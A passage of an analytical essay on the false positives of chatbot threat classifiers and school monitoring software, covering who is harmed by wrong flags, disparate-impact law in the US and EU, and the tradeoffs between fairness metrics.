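
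Allegheny is a better counterexample, because human oversight there did limit a real disparity. Green had already noted the county's staff as an exception, based on the 2020 study. Their success seems to have depended on extra information, time to use it and an accurate idea of the software's faults. A company would need to show that its own reviewers have all three.

Newer evidence also weakens Green's claim that explaining software to its users doesn't help. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), participants made parole decisions alone, with AI advice, and with AI advice plus a graphic showing the AI's bias. The graphic made the decisions they reached with the AI fairer. Most of the explanations Green discusses were meant to show how software reaches its answers, but the graphic showed how the AI was unfair, which is closer to what Allegheny's staff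 had worked out for themselves. A chat company could tell reviewers, for example, that its classifier scores rap lyrics too high.

A general warning about automation bias is probably too weak to prevent it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains that the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to help the people overseeing them "to remain aware" of the bias. Green cites research in which the bias persisted even after training and explicit instructions to check the machine.

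### Language models as second readers

A second human reader for every flag would be expensive. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) models the number of posts a team can review in a day as:

posts reviewed = (moderators × posts per hour × hours worked) ÷ readers per post

Having two people read every post halves the number a team can review. But a company could give a second reader only the cases the first reader did not dismiss. In the invented example, that is 581 of 10,090 chats, which at ten minutes each would add 97 hours to about 1,700. This would provide a second check on decisions about the people closest to a ban or a referral, but it would not catch real threats that the first reader dismissed.

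A company could also use a language model to help its reviewers. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) reviews research in which models gave inconsistent final verdicts but were good at picking out the troubling passages and the relevant rules. It also suggests using them to check moderators' written reasons for vagueness or misunderstandings, as some have done for academic peer reviewers. Highlighting passages carries a risk because, as Green notes, people give more weight to whatever an algorithm emphasizes. If a model highlighted a stabbing in a novelist's draft but not the chapter number that suggests it is fiction, the novelist would look more dangerous to the reviewer.

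*LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) trains a second system to estimate when a language-model moderator is likely to be wrong, so that people read only those cases. This saves money, but nobody would read a chat that both systems were confidently wrong about, and unfamiliar dialect seems a likely cause of such errors. Better instructions may not be enough either. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that moderation depends on context, time and intention, while AI can only draw on the past. For example, a model trained last year may still treat a phrase as a threat after it has become a joke.

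A second reviewer helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. GLM often misjudged reclaimed slurs, and it would probably repeat most of those errors if it were used to check its own flags.

### What a company would have to record

To tell which of the four invented cases it is in, a company would need to count how many of each group's harmless chats were flagged and how many remained flagged after review. This requires records of dismissed flags as well as bans. For each flag, the useful details are the score, what the reviewer could see, how long they spent, their verdict and reason, and whether anyone else read the chat.

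Companies seldom know a user's race, but they can label a chat as containing dialect, fiction, a reclaimed slur, a quoted threat or signs of OCD. They also need people other than the reviewers being tested to judge which flagged chats were harmless. A separate panel could reread a random sample of kept and dismissed chats without seeing the score or the first verdict. For chats in dialect, the panel should include people who speak it. Its members will sometimes disagree, as the readers in Chicago did, and the company should record those disagreements.

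By a standard calculation, a company needs about 430 harmless flagged chats from each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between clearing rates of 95 and 90 percent. With 100 from each, it would usually miss that difference, even though reviewers would be failing to clear twice the share of harmless chats in one group as in the other.

A company can't learn why reviewers err from records alone, but it could measure automation bias by randomly hiding the classifier's score from half of its reviewers and comparing the two groups' verdicts on the same chats. It could test the value of the account history the same way. Both tests would require more staff to read private conversations, so the company should run them on chats it has already flagged.

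Appeals provide weaker evidence. OpenAI says it reviews them "to confirm the outcome," but doesn't say whether the person reviewing an appeal sees the first reviewer's verdict. Users can appeal only if they know they have lost something, so someone OpenAI reported to the police but didn't ban might never get the chance.

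## What does a wrong flag cost, and who pays most?

When a reviewer reads a harmless user's chat and dismisses the flag, the user will probably never know. If the reviewer wrongly upholds the flag, the user can lose an account or their family's trust, or spend a night in a cell. Some people have much more to lose at each step than others, so a classifier could make errors at the same rate for two groups and still harm one of them more.

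Chatbot companies have published almost nothing about what happened to the people they wrongly flagged. The closest evidence comes from American schools, where thousands of districts pay for monitoring software such as Gaggle, GoGuardian or Lightspeed Alert. The software scans what students write on school accounts and devices for signs that they may hurt themselves or others.

*'Why does my boyfriend hit me?'* (Bryan and Lurye, 2025), an investigation for the Seattle Times and the Associated Press, describes how Gaggle works. The software sends a screenshot of anything suspicious to a Gaggle employee, who alerts the school if the problem might be serious. In an emergency, Gaggle phones school officials, and if nobody answers, it may ask the police to check on the student. About 1,500 districts use the software to track some 6 million students.

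OpenAI describes nearly the same sequence for ChatGPT. But Gaggle also reads homework and email, and looks for bullying as well as threats, so we can infer little about a threat classifier from its error rates. The harm from a wrong flag is more comparable, because it depends mostly on what parents, schools and police do after an alert.

### How often the schools found nothing

Gaggle alerted the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds to be nonissues, including more than 200 that came from homework (Lurye, 2025, *Schools are using AI to spy on students*). In one case, a student had edited a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health."

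Officials judged only about a third of these alerts to be real problems of any kind, and if Gaggle followed its usual process, its reviewers had already screened them all. Officials also said the software had detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. Even if 60 of those came in the ten months, they would make up one alert in 20. These officials defended the software, so their labels probably don't exaggerate its errors.

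In Vancouver, Washington, nearly 2,200 students, about one in ten, had an alert between October 2023 and October 2024. At the district's arts school, about one in four did, and the principal's office called in a sophomore over a short story with a mildly violent scene. Arts students may simply write more stories and poems on their laptops, which would fit how OpenAI's moderation service treated television scripts. They may also be in more distress than other students, and the figures don't separate true alerts from false ones.

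### A stranger reads it

Having a stranger read a private text is the mildest of these harms and the most common among harmless people. Its severity depends on what else the text contains. When reporters asked the Vancouver district what kinds of writing set off alerts, officials accidentally gave them access to almost 3,500 unredacted documents with no password protection. The files included poems, college essays and role-play sessions with chatbots. At least six students had written about being gay or transgender or about struggling with gender dysphoria, and the alerts may have outed them to school staff.

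Software can expose a student's private life even when it reads the text correctly. One gay teenager in Vancouver wrote in an online diary about homophobic parents. The distress was real, but the alert also revealed something to adults at school that the student may not have told anyone there. When an alert is a false positive, the student is exposed in the same way but gets no help.

A ChatGPT reviewer with limited access to user information may not know whose secret they are reading, which should make the harm smaller than at a school, where staff see the student every day. But a review queue gathers users' most sensitive messages in one place, so a leak from it would do more damage than a leak of random chats. After the Vancouver release, Gaggle changed its system to require a Gaggle login for screenshots more than 72 hours old. Anyone with the link can still open newer ones, because Gaggle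 wants emergency contacts to be able to read alerts on their phones late at night.

### An account disappears

Students in a photography class in Lawrence lost pictures from their Google Drives because Gaggle flagged the pictures as possible nudity. Some had copies on their own devices and used them to show that it was a false alarm. A student whose only computer belonged to the school would have had no copies to use as proof.

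A ban from ChatGPT could create the same problem, since it may lock users out of the conversations that would prove their innocence. OpenAI tells banned users to appeal and to include any relevant context about how they used the service. Its help page lists "violence and self-harm" as a single kind of violation. If a notice used only that heading, the user wouldn't know whether OpenAI thought they wanted to kill somebody else or themselves, and would have trouble supplying the right context.

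Some users say that OpenAI rejects appeals too fast for anyone to have read them. One self-described romance author reported a rejection after 16 minutes. Another user, Madbaron (2026), wrote in *Banned for no reason, terrible support* in July 2026 that they lost their account in a mass ban, appealed right away and got an automatic reply that the decision stood. According to Madbaron, people who hadn't appealed got their accounts back, while those whose appeals had been rejected stayed banned because support couldn't override the rejection.

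A staff member on OpenAI's forum confirmed that there had been a mass suspension on July 5, 2026, and that OpenAI's status updates had reported the affected accounts as resolved. But the staff member also wrote that OpenAI had banned Madbaron a day earlier, and that a specialized team had reviewed the case manually. If so, Madbaron was wrong about both the cause of the ban and the automatic rejection. The staff member had first said that the account probably needed an individual review, then explained that support could not start a second review after a final decision.

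Nothing in the exchange links either the mass suspension or Madbaron's ban to violence, and OpenAI's staff didn't say how many accounts were affected. It is still a useful example of what an appeal can and can't do. OpenAI can fix an error that hits many accounts at once, because the pattern is visible. A user hit by an individual error has to persuade a stranger in writing, apparently with only one chance. That probably favors fluent, calm writers. Someone in a manic episode, or someone whose dialect the first reviewer misread, may be misread again on appeal.

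### A parent or a school hears about it

Telling a parent can be the most useful thing a monitoring system does. A counselor in Vancouver told Bryan and Lurye that families often don't know their child is in trouble, and that the district contacts parents immediately in about half of cases. But telling a parent can do great harm when the parent is hostile. In Durham, North Carolina, an LGBTQ+ advocate told the school board that a self-harm alert had led to a student being outed to an unsupportive family. Most Durham staff members surveyed had found Gaggle helpful, but the board voted in 2023 to stop using it.

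The best evidence on whether this happens more to some students comes from surveys by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights nonprofit. The center (2024) asked 1,129 students at monitored schools whether monitoring had caused any of the following for them or another student at their school.

| What happened because of monitoring | LGBTQ+ students who reported it | Other students who reported it |
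|---|---|---|
| A student got in trouble for something they did online | 55% | 41% |
| A student got in trouble for that, or for how they reacted when confronted | 65% | 53% |
| Monitoring outed a student as LGBTQ+ | 18% | 10% |

Students with a formal plan for a disability also reported outing more often than those without one, 17 percent against 9 percent.

These figures count students who had experienced a case or knew of one, so they don't show that monitoring outed 18 percent of LGBTQ+ students. LGBTQ+ students probably have more LGBTQ+ friends and hear about more cases. The answers also mix correct alerts with false ones. The survey is decent evidence that monitoring outs students in many schools and that LGBTQ+ students worry about it for good reason, but it can't give an error rate for any group.

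The harm may also have become less common. In the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Off Task* (2023), 29 percent of LGBTQ+ students reported an outing, compared with 18 percent a year later. The center's *Hand in hand*, based on a summer 2025 survey, found that outings and police contact remained significant but had not become more common since the 2023–24 school year. By that survey, 89 percent of teachers said their school monitored students' activity.

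OpenAI's trusted-contact feature avoids some of this harm because the user chooses the contact and the message leaves out the chat. An alert about a teenager, however, goes to the linked parent. If the chat was about that parent's violence or homophobia, the parent may be the worst person to alert. Even an alert that quotes nothing can lead a parent to demand to see the conversation.

### The police come

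In August 2023, a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee joked about killing Mexicans in a chat with classmates on a school account. Her friends had teased her about her tanned complexion and called her Mexican, and she made the joke when one of them asked about her plans for Thursday. Gaggle flagged the message, and she was arrested that morning. According to her family, officers interrogated and strip-searched her, she spent the night in a cell, and her parents could not speak to her until the next day. A court then ordered eight weeks of house arrest, 20 days at an alternative school and a psychological evaluation.

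Her mother calls the comment wrong and stupid but not a threat, and the teasing that came before it supports her view. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, told Lurye that the school hadn't used the software as intended and that he wished the school had treated the joke as "a teachable moment, not a law enforcement moment."

Tennessee had passed a law that year requiring schools to immediately report any threat of mass violence against a school to the police. Such a law removes much of the discretion that school staff in Lawrence used to dismiss two-thirds of their alerts. Canada has considered a legal duty for chatbot companies to report threats, which could have the same effect unless it left reviewers time to read the conversation and freedom to decide that it was harmless.

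The same thing can happen without school software. Lurye describes a Florida teenager who joked about school shootings in a private Snapchat story. Snapchat's automated detection picked up the joke, the company alerted the FBI, and police arrested her on school grounds within hours. This is closer to a referral by OpenAI, since a private company reported its own user. At a Florida school testing Lightspeed Alert, two students typed something threatening about a teacher and deleted it. A schoolmate said staff took them away about five minutes later.

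Poorer and disabled students may meet the police this way more often. In the Center's 2023 survey, teachers at monitored schools reported police involvement more often if they worked in special education or at Title I schools, which receive federal money because many of their students are poor.

| Teachers who reported it in 2023 | Title I schools | Other schools | Special education | Other teachers |
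|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police or another public-safety body follows up on alerts outside school hours | 46% | 24% | 53% | 23% |
| Teacher knows a student whom police contacted because of monitoring | 42% | 34% | 46% | 30% |

The gap is much larger for alerts outside school hours than for known police contacts. Schools that serve poor children were about twice as likely to leave evening alerts to the police, which leaves out the people most likely to recognize a joke. By 2024, though, the share of teachers who knew of a police contact had fallen from 38 to 24 percent, and the Center found no notable differences in that share between groups of teachers. The teachers' answers show how widespread police contact was, but not how many students it affected or how many of those students were harmless.

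Poorer students may also be flagged more because the software monitors more of what they write. In 2021, 71 percent of teachers reported monitoring on school-issued devices and only 16 percent on students' own, according to THE Journal's *Student Device Monitoring a Threat to LGBTQI+ Students, Student Expression* (2021). A student with a private laptop could keep a diary that the software didn't monitor. That protection has since weakened, as 29 percent of teachers at monitored schools reported monitoring on personal devices in 2025. In the 2023 survey, Black and Hispanic students were also more likely to charge their phones from a school computer. About half of all students who had done so said the monitoring software then began to copy material from the phone.

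A visit from the police is also more dangerous for some people than for others. By the Washington Post's count, American police shoot and kill Black people at more than twice the rate of white people, relative to population, and about one in five of the people they shoot dead has shown signs of mental illness. These figures cover all police encounters, most of which have nothing to do with software, and the risk of death in any one visit is very small. But they suggest that a wrong referral to the police is, on average, more dangerous for Black users than for white users, and for mentally ill users than for healthy ones.

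Immigrants have another reason to fear a needless report. In the Center's 2025 survey, 17 percent of teachers said their school or district shared student information with immigration authorities. The question covered records such as grades and attendance, not monitoring alerts, but a family without legal status could reasonably see any contact with officials as a threat.

### Hospital or jail

Florida's Baker Act lets authorities require a mental-health evaluation of someone who poses a risk to themselves or others, even if the person refuses. In Polk County, officers told the school board that the district's safety program had received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years and that these had led to 72 involuntary hospitalizations, about one for every seven alerts.

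That ratio probably overstates how often a typical alert ends in hospital. Polk has more than 100,000 students, so 500 alerts in four years is about one a year for every 800 students. In Vancouver, one student in ten was the subject of an alert in a single year. The Polk figure may therefore include only the more serious alerts, which reached the officers. Lurye doesn't report how many of the 72 children were in real danger. Some may be alive because of an alert, and a hold that ends after the evaluation isn't necessarily a mistake, since its purpose is to find out whether the child is in danger.

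A needless hold is still a serious harm. Sam Boyd, an attorney with the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil-rights group, said that many children remember involuntary examination as "really traumatic and damaging." It may also teach a child not to tell anyone the next time. Some groups face such holds more often than others. In England, official statistics show that Black people are detained under the Mental Health Act at more than three times the rate of white people. Part of that difference may reflect illness and late access to care rather than error, but a wrong referral still sends a Black user into a system that detains Black people far more often.

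Two chatbot cases have gone as far as an arrest, one involving Anthropic and one OpenAI. Neither is an established false positive.

In September 2026 a Florida woman allegedly told Anthropic's chatbot Claude that she was going to "shoot up" a sheriff's office, and early the next morning mentioned getting a new gun. According to the arrest report cited in Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026), Anthropic's systems flagged the messages, and a human team reviewed them and reported them to the police. Anthropic has not confirmed how it handled the chat. Deputies detained her at home without incident. Wilkins's *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (2026) recounts that she faces a charge of making a written threat of violence, a second-degree felony in Florida, and that the local sheriff says she admitted to using Claude like a "diary."

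If the sheriff's account of her remark is accurate, she may have been venting in a chat she thought nobody else would read, or she may have been writing down a plan. The mention of a new gun gave reviewers a real reason to worry. A conviction wouldn't fully settle whether she was venting or planning, because the charge concerns the written threat and not whether she would have carried it out. The case may depend on whether words typed into a chatbot as a private diary are a threat to anyone. Nobody reviews a paper diary, so its writer runs almost no risk of this charge. People who use a chatbot as a diary because they have nobody to talk to may not know they are taking this risk.

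The Brazilian case took longer. Rijo summarizes a news report, itself based on BBC reporting, about a 36-year-old farmer in Espírito Santo state who is accused of using ChatGPT for two months to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking the police. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's justice ministry. The authorities held him for 54 days and released him on August 13 with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son.

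His lawyer denies his guilt and says that OpenAI gave investigators only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If the replies were left out, the police could not tell who had raised the subject of violence, or whether he and ChatGPT were writing a story. The audit of television scripts found that a chatbot can add violence that the user didn't request, so the missing replies could matter. They could also make him look worse, for instance if ChatGPT had urged him to stop and he had gone on. OpenAI could remove this doubt by including the whole conversation in every referral.

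The referral may have saved a child if the accusation is right, but if it is wrong, a man spent almost eight weeks in custody and lost contact with his son over something he never meant to do. His release doesn't settle whether the accusation is right, and an acquittal wouldn't either, since a court can acquit for lack of proof. Wherever the referral comes from, such a detention is hardest on people who can't afford to miss work or hire a good lawyer.

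### Taking a flag to court

Students in Lawrence have gone further than most in challenging the software, and their case shows how slow a challenge can be. Nine current and former students sued the district in August 2025, alleging that its monitoring violated their rights to privacy and a free press. The district had agreed in 2024 to exempt student journalists from Gaggle, which could otherwise access their confidential notes, but the plaintiffs say it never honored the exemption.

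During the case, the district replaced Gaggle with a similar product, ManagedMethods, without a school board vote. When student journalists requested records of the change, the district estimated that the request could involve about 10,000 documents and asked for almost $13,000 to process them. Federal judge Kathryn Vratil found that the district had broken the state's open-records law, and later that it had not acted in good faith. In July 2026 she ordered it to pay the students $112,425 in legal fees and $1,055 in costs, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district has to pay student plaintiffs $113,000 in attorney fees* (2026).

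None of this decides whether the monitoring is lawful. *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit* (Schneider, 2026) reports that a jury trial is due in January 2027. Vratil has dismissed the graduates' requests for an order against the district because the district's policies no longer apply to them (Lawrence Journal-World, *Federal judge finds Lawrence school district violated open records law*, 2026). A student can easily leave school before a court rules, so the people a wrong flag has already hurt may not be able to get the policy changed. A banned ChatGPT user could face a similar obstacle if a court decided that a former customer has no stake in how OpenAI reviews chats.

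Records are scarce elsewhere too. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University, is suing a Texas school district for information about its surveillance software. In January 2026 the institute asked the court to rule without a trial (*Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment*, 2026). Lurye notes that the software companies keep their false-alarm rates private, so the public learns them only when a school does its own count, as Lawrence did.

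### People who stop writing

False positives also harm some people who were never flagged. When a student in Owasso, Oklahoma, learned that Gaggle was monitoring her school laptop, she stopped using it to search for anything personal, even questions about her period, because she didn't want the office to call her in. "I was too scared to be curious," she told Bryan and Lurye. No count of wrong flags would include her, and one well-publicized mistake could have the same effect on thousands of students.

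Some survey evidence suggests this is common. Education Week (2022) reported that the Center's research had found a chilling effect on students' online activity. In 2024, only 38 percent of LGBTQ+ students at monitored schools were comfortable with the monitoring, compared with 60 percent of others. LGBTQ+ students are also more likely to suffer from depression and suicidal thoughts and to look for support online, so the group with the most to gain from asking for help may be the most reluctant to write about it. However, these surveys rely on self-reports, and students who are uncomfortable with monitoring may still write about their problems.

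Other students keep writing but hide it. The Vancouver counselor said Gaggle was good at catching suicide and self-harm, but that students find a workaround once they know it is flagging them. In the 2023 survey, four in ten students said they got around filters or monitoring, including 55 percent of those with a disability plan and 29 percent of the rest. When students do this, the software may miss real crises as well as harmless diaries.

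Being watched can also help. A middle school student near Seattle, possibly a trafficking victim, knew that a staff member was reading the student's writing and used Gaggle to ask for help. Nobody knows which effect is larger. Bryan and Lurye found no independent research showing that monitoring lowers student suicide rates or violence, and a 2023 RAND study found only "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks. Benjamin Boudreaux, who co-wrote it, said that more alerts won't improve suicide prevention in a school without enough counselors. Vancouver's latest three-year Gaggle contract cost $328,036, about as much as one extra counselor.

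No study appears to have measured whether people tell ChatGPT less once they learn that staff may read their chats. The stakes may be higher than at school, because some users tell a chatbot things they have told no one else. Someone who stops using ChatGPT after reading about the Florida arrest might talk to a friend, or switch to a model that runs on their own computer and would alert no one if their life were in danger.

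## What counts as an unfair share of the false positives?

Suppose a threat classifier wrongly flags harmless chats by Black users twice as often as harmless chats by white users, and nobody at the company intended it. The disparity may be illegal, depending on the country and on who runs the software. People can also disagree about whether it is unfair, because they can reasonably compare different errors and reach contradictory conclusions.

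### Disparate impact in US law

The legal idea that a neutral rule can discriminate comes from employment law. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), an employer required a high-school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Both requirements kept out Black applicants disproportionately, and neither was closely related to job performance. Although lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, the Supreme Court ruled against the company because it read the law as also banning practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation."

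Congress wrote the disparate-impact doctrine into Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act, in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion that attacks the doctrine, explains how a claim works. A worker must show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer shows this, the worker can still win by showing that it refused to adopt an equally effective practice with a smaller impact.

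Title VII doesn't protect chatbot users, but the same steps would suit their complaints. A critic would have to name the stage that causes the gap, such as the classifier or the reviewers. The company could easily show a good reason for scanning chats, since it hopes to prevent killings. The main dispute would probably be over whether a fairer method works as well, and the critic might have a strong case there. Researchers who audited image filters in 2026 almost closed a dialect gap by adding a little dialect text to the training data.

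Federal agencies adopted the four-fifths rule in 1978 as a rule of thumb for spotting disparate impact. They generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of disparate impact if it is less than 80 percent of the highest group's rate (Code of Federal Regulations, 2010). If an employer hires 50 percent of its white applicants and 30 percent of its Black applicants, the ratio is 60 percent, and the employer has to justify its method.

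The four-fifths rule works badly for rare events. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 0.2 percent of one group's harmless chats and 0.1 percent of everyone else's. If "selection" means getting through without a flag, the rates are 99.8 and 99.9 percent, and their ratio is nearly 1, so the classifier passes. If "selection" means being wrongly flagged, the lower rate is half the higher one, so the classifier fails. A company could choose the first calculation and truthfully report that it meets the rule.

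### The federal retreat

In April 2025 President Trump signed an order telling all agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025). The order told the attorney general to repeal or amend disparate-impact rules under Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers organizations receiving federal money. In December 2025 the Department of Justice (2025) deleted the ban on practices with a discriminatory "effect" from its Title VI rules, which now cover only intentional discrimination. The Department of Transportation (2026) followed in June 2026, and the Education Department followed in July, according to Ma's *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).

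The Education Department's change matters most here, because school districts receive federal money and many of them monitor what students write. Ma notes that the department's standard had mostly affected school discipline. If monitoring software led a district to suspend Black students more often for harmless jokes, the department could once have called that discrimination without proof of intent. Students can't sue under Title VI's disparate-impact rules themselves, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private plaintiffs may not enforce them.

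Employment law has changed less. In June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the 1978 guidelines, which contain the four-fifths rule, are unconstitutional. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) planned to withdraw them in November, effective January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the plan went to the White House for review, but no final version seems to have appeared by early December. Even without the guidelines, workers and state agencies can bring claims under Title VII because, as American Banker's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* points out, neither an agency nor the president can repeal a statute.

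The federal agency most relevant to a ChatGPT user is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a ban on unfair business practices. A majority of its commissioners first treated discrimination as an unfair practice in October 2022, in a settlement with a car dealer. The *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims*, issued in August 2026, ended that approach. The agency can still act against a practice that causes substantial harm if consumers can't reasonably avoid the harm and the benefits don't outweigh it. In principle, that could cover a company that carelessly reported harmless users to the police, but the fact that most of those users were Black would no longer be grounds for the FTC to act.

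The FTC and the Office of Legal Counsel argue that almost every policy affects groups differently, so companies that fear lawsuits will start making decisions by race. Free Press, an advocacy group, replies in *The FTC Has Joined the Trump Administration's War on Racial Justice* that most algorithms reflect their data and design choices without anyone intending to discriminate. Free Press's argument seems stronger for threat classifiers. The dialect gaps in toxicity classifiers probably began with crowdworkers who misread harmless tweets, and a ban on intentional discrimination would not cover that. The agencies' argument is stronger against some remedies, such as a separate threshold for each race.

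Free Press also fears that the FTC could use a policy it proposed in July 2026, on "ideologically motivated distortions" in what AI systems tell people, against companies that correct their models for bias. The policy may not apply to threat classifiers, because users never see their scores. But a cautious American company now has some reason not to check its flags for racial gaps, because written records of a gap could hurt it in state court and records of a fix could attract attention from federal regulators.

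### What European law asks

The European Union comes closer to asking for an error rate. Article 15 of its 2022 Digital Services Act requires companies that moderate users' content to publish regular reports with "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated tools. Article 42 requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to break these figures down by official EU language. Such a report could show that a filter errs more often in Polish than in German, but not whether it errs more often on Turkish-German slang or on posts by Muslims writing in standard German.

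The Act doesn't define the rate of error. A platform could report the share of its decisions that it reversed on appeal, which leaves out everyone who gave up or never knew they could appeal.

How the Act applies to chatbots is also unsettled. It covers services that store or pass on what users supply, and lawmakers wrote it with social networks, marketplaces and search engines in mind. OpenAI's published EU user numbers for ChatGPT's search feature are well above the 45 million threshold for a very large search engine. But only very large platforms have to publish the language breakdown, so classifying ChatGPT as a search engine would not require OpenAI to publish one. Article 18 requires hosting services to tell the authorities when they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety, but it does not require them to count the reports that were wrong.

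The EU's AI Act removes an obstacle to measuring gaps between groups for some systems. European data-protection law restricts the use of sensitive data such as race, religion, health and sexual orientation, which a company would need to measure those gaps. Article 10 of the AI Act lets providers of high-risk systems use such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, on conditions that include limiting access and deleting the data afterwards. The list of high-risk systems includes some software used by or for the police, but probably not a company's own scan of its users' chats. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the allowance to other AI systems. The extension would permit a chatbot company to measure bias in its threat classifier but would not require it to.

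No law passed or proposed in 2026 on reporting threats from chatbots appears to require companies to measure their errors by group. One of the closest rules is California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026 and covers companion chatbots. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis service referral notices they sent to users, but not how many people needed one.

### Four ways to compare groups

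Without a legal standard, a company has to choose its own measure. The earlier example had 10 million conversations, 100 of them real threats, and a classifier with 90 percent recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent. Suppose one group of users writes 1 million of those conversations, and the classifier wrongly flags 0.2 percent of the group's harmless ones. If real threats are as rare in this group as among other users, the group accounts for ten of the 100.

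The smaller group then receives about 2,000 false flags and everyone else about 9,000. The group has 10 percent of the conversations but gets about 18 percent of the false flags. The overall false-positive rate rises from 0.10 to 0.11 percent, and a company that watched only that rate might not notice.

For the last row of the table, suppose also that the smaller group has 50,000 users with 20 conversations each, and the other 900,000 users have 10 each.

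| Measure | Formula, applied to each group | Smaller group | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | harmless conversations flagged ÷ harmless conversations | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Precision | real threats flagged ÷ conversations flagged | 0.45% | 0.89% |
| Share of conversations flagged | conversations flagged ÷ all conversations | 0.201% | 0.101% |
| False flags per 100,000 users | harmless conversations flagged ÷ users × 100,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 |

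Each measure gives a possible definition of fairness, which is that both groups should have the same value on it. Here the smaller group does worse on all four.

Real threats are so rare that a group's false-positive rate is almost identical to the share of its conversations that are flagged. A company can therefore compare groups' false-positive rates fairly well before anyone has decided which flags were wrong. This stops working after human review, when a larger share of the remaining flags are real threats.

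The gap is widest, at four to one, when false flags are counted per user, because these users also chat twice as much. If the company fixed the classifier so that it wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of harmless conversations in both groups, the smaller group would still receive 2,000 false flags per 100,000 users, against 1,000 for the rest. Some people chat a lot because they are ill, isolated or afraid, which makes their extra flags harder to justify than the extra parking tickets that frequent drivers get. A person with OCD who asks the same question twenty times a day risks a false flag each time. The company can reduce that risk by having one reviewer look at the account once, instead of treating each conversation as fresh evidence.

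### Why equal errors and equal precision conflict

In 2016 the news organization ProPublica examined COMPAS, a risk score for American defendants, in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated about 45 percent of Black defendants and about 23 percent of white defendants as medium or high risk. These figures were largely correct, as was the vendor's reply that the score's precision was similar for both groups, meaning that Black and white defendants with the same rating were about equally likely to reoffend.

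Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, showed why this can happen with one equation, which holds for any classifier:

false-positive rate = [base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × recall

The equation implies that two groups with the same precision and recall but different base rates must have different false-positive rates, except in trivial cases such as a classifier that never makes a false flag.

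The conflict also occurs in reverse. Suppose two groups have a million conversations each, and real threats are twice as common in one of them. The classifier has 90 percent recall and a 0.1 percent false-positive rate for both groups.

| | Group with fewer threats | Group with more threats |
|---|---|---|
| Real threats | 10 | 20 |
| Real threats flagged | 9 | 18 |
| Harmless conversations flagged | 1,000 | 1,000 |
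| Precision | 0.9% | 1.8% |

Harmless people in the two groups are equally likely to be wrongly flagged, but a flag is half as likely to be right in the group with fewer threats. To equalize precision without losing recall, the company would have to halve the false flags in that group. Harmless people in the other group would then be twice as likely to be wrongly flagged, because their group contains more threats.

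Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves, before anyone sets a threshold. They considered three requirements. The scores should be accurate in each group, so that 1 percent of the chats scored 1 percent are real threats. The average score of harmless chats should be the same in both groups, and so should the average score of real threats.

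Call the average score of harmless chats x, the average score of real threats y, and the base rate b. If the scores are accurate, their average across a whole group must equal the base rate:

b = b × y + (1 − b) × x

which rearranges to

x ÷ (1 − y) = b ÷ (1 − b)

If x and y are the same in both groups, the left side is the same too, so the base rates must match. The only exception is a classifier that scores every harmless chat 0 and every real threat 1. No threat classifier can do that, so a company whose groups have different base rates cannot meet all three conditions.

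These results don't excuse every gap. In Chouldechova's equation, if recall and precision are the same for both groups, a false-positive rate five times as high requires real threats to be about five times as common. The toxicity classifiers that Sap and colleagues tested had a gap of that size between African American English and white-aligned English. A company that blamed a similar gap in its threat classifier on base rates would need evidence that users who write in the dialect threaten people about five times as often. Its own flags would not be evidence, because if reviewers escalate dialect chats more readily, the company's records will show more "threats" in dialect whether or not more exist.

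### When precision misleads

Another weakness of precision as a test of fairness is that it averages over everyone the classifier flags, and groups can differ in how many borderline and obvious cases they contain.

Suppose the software perfectly estimates how likely each chat is to be a real threat. In the first pair of groups below, the company flags any chat with at least a 0.5 percent chance. In the second pair, it uses the same threshold for group C but flags group D's chats at 0.2 percent or higher. All the figures are invented.

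| Group | Borderline chats flagged | Obvious cases flagged | Expected real threats | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 at 0.5% | 50 at 20% | 15 | 1.4% |
| B | 1,000 at 0.5% | none | 5 | 0.5% |
| C | 1,000 at 0.5% | none | 5 | 0.5% |
| D | 1,000 at 0.2% | 10 at 30% | 5 | 0.5% |

Groups A and B face the same standard, but B's lower precision makes it look as if the company flags B on weaker evidence. Groups C and D have the same precision, which looks fair, although D's users are flagged at less than half the risk required for C's. Ten obvious cases in D are enough to raise its precision to match C's.

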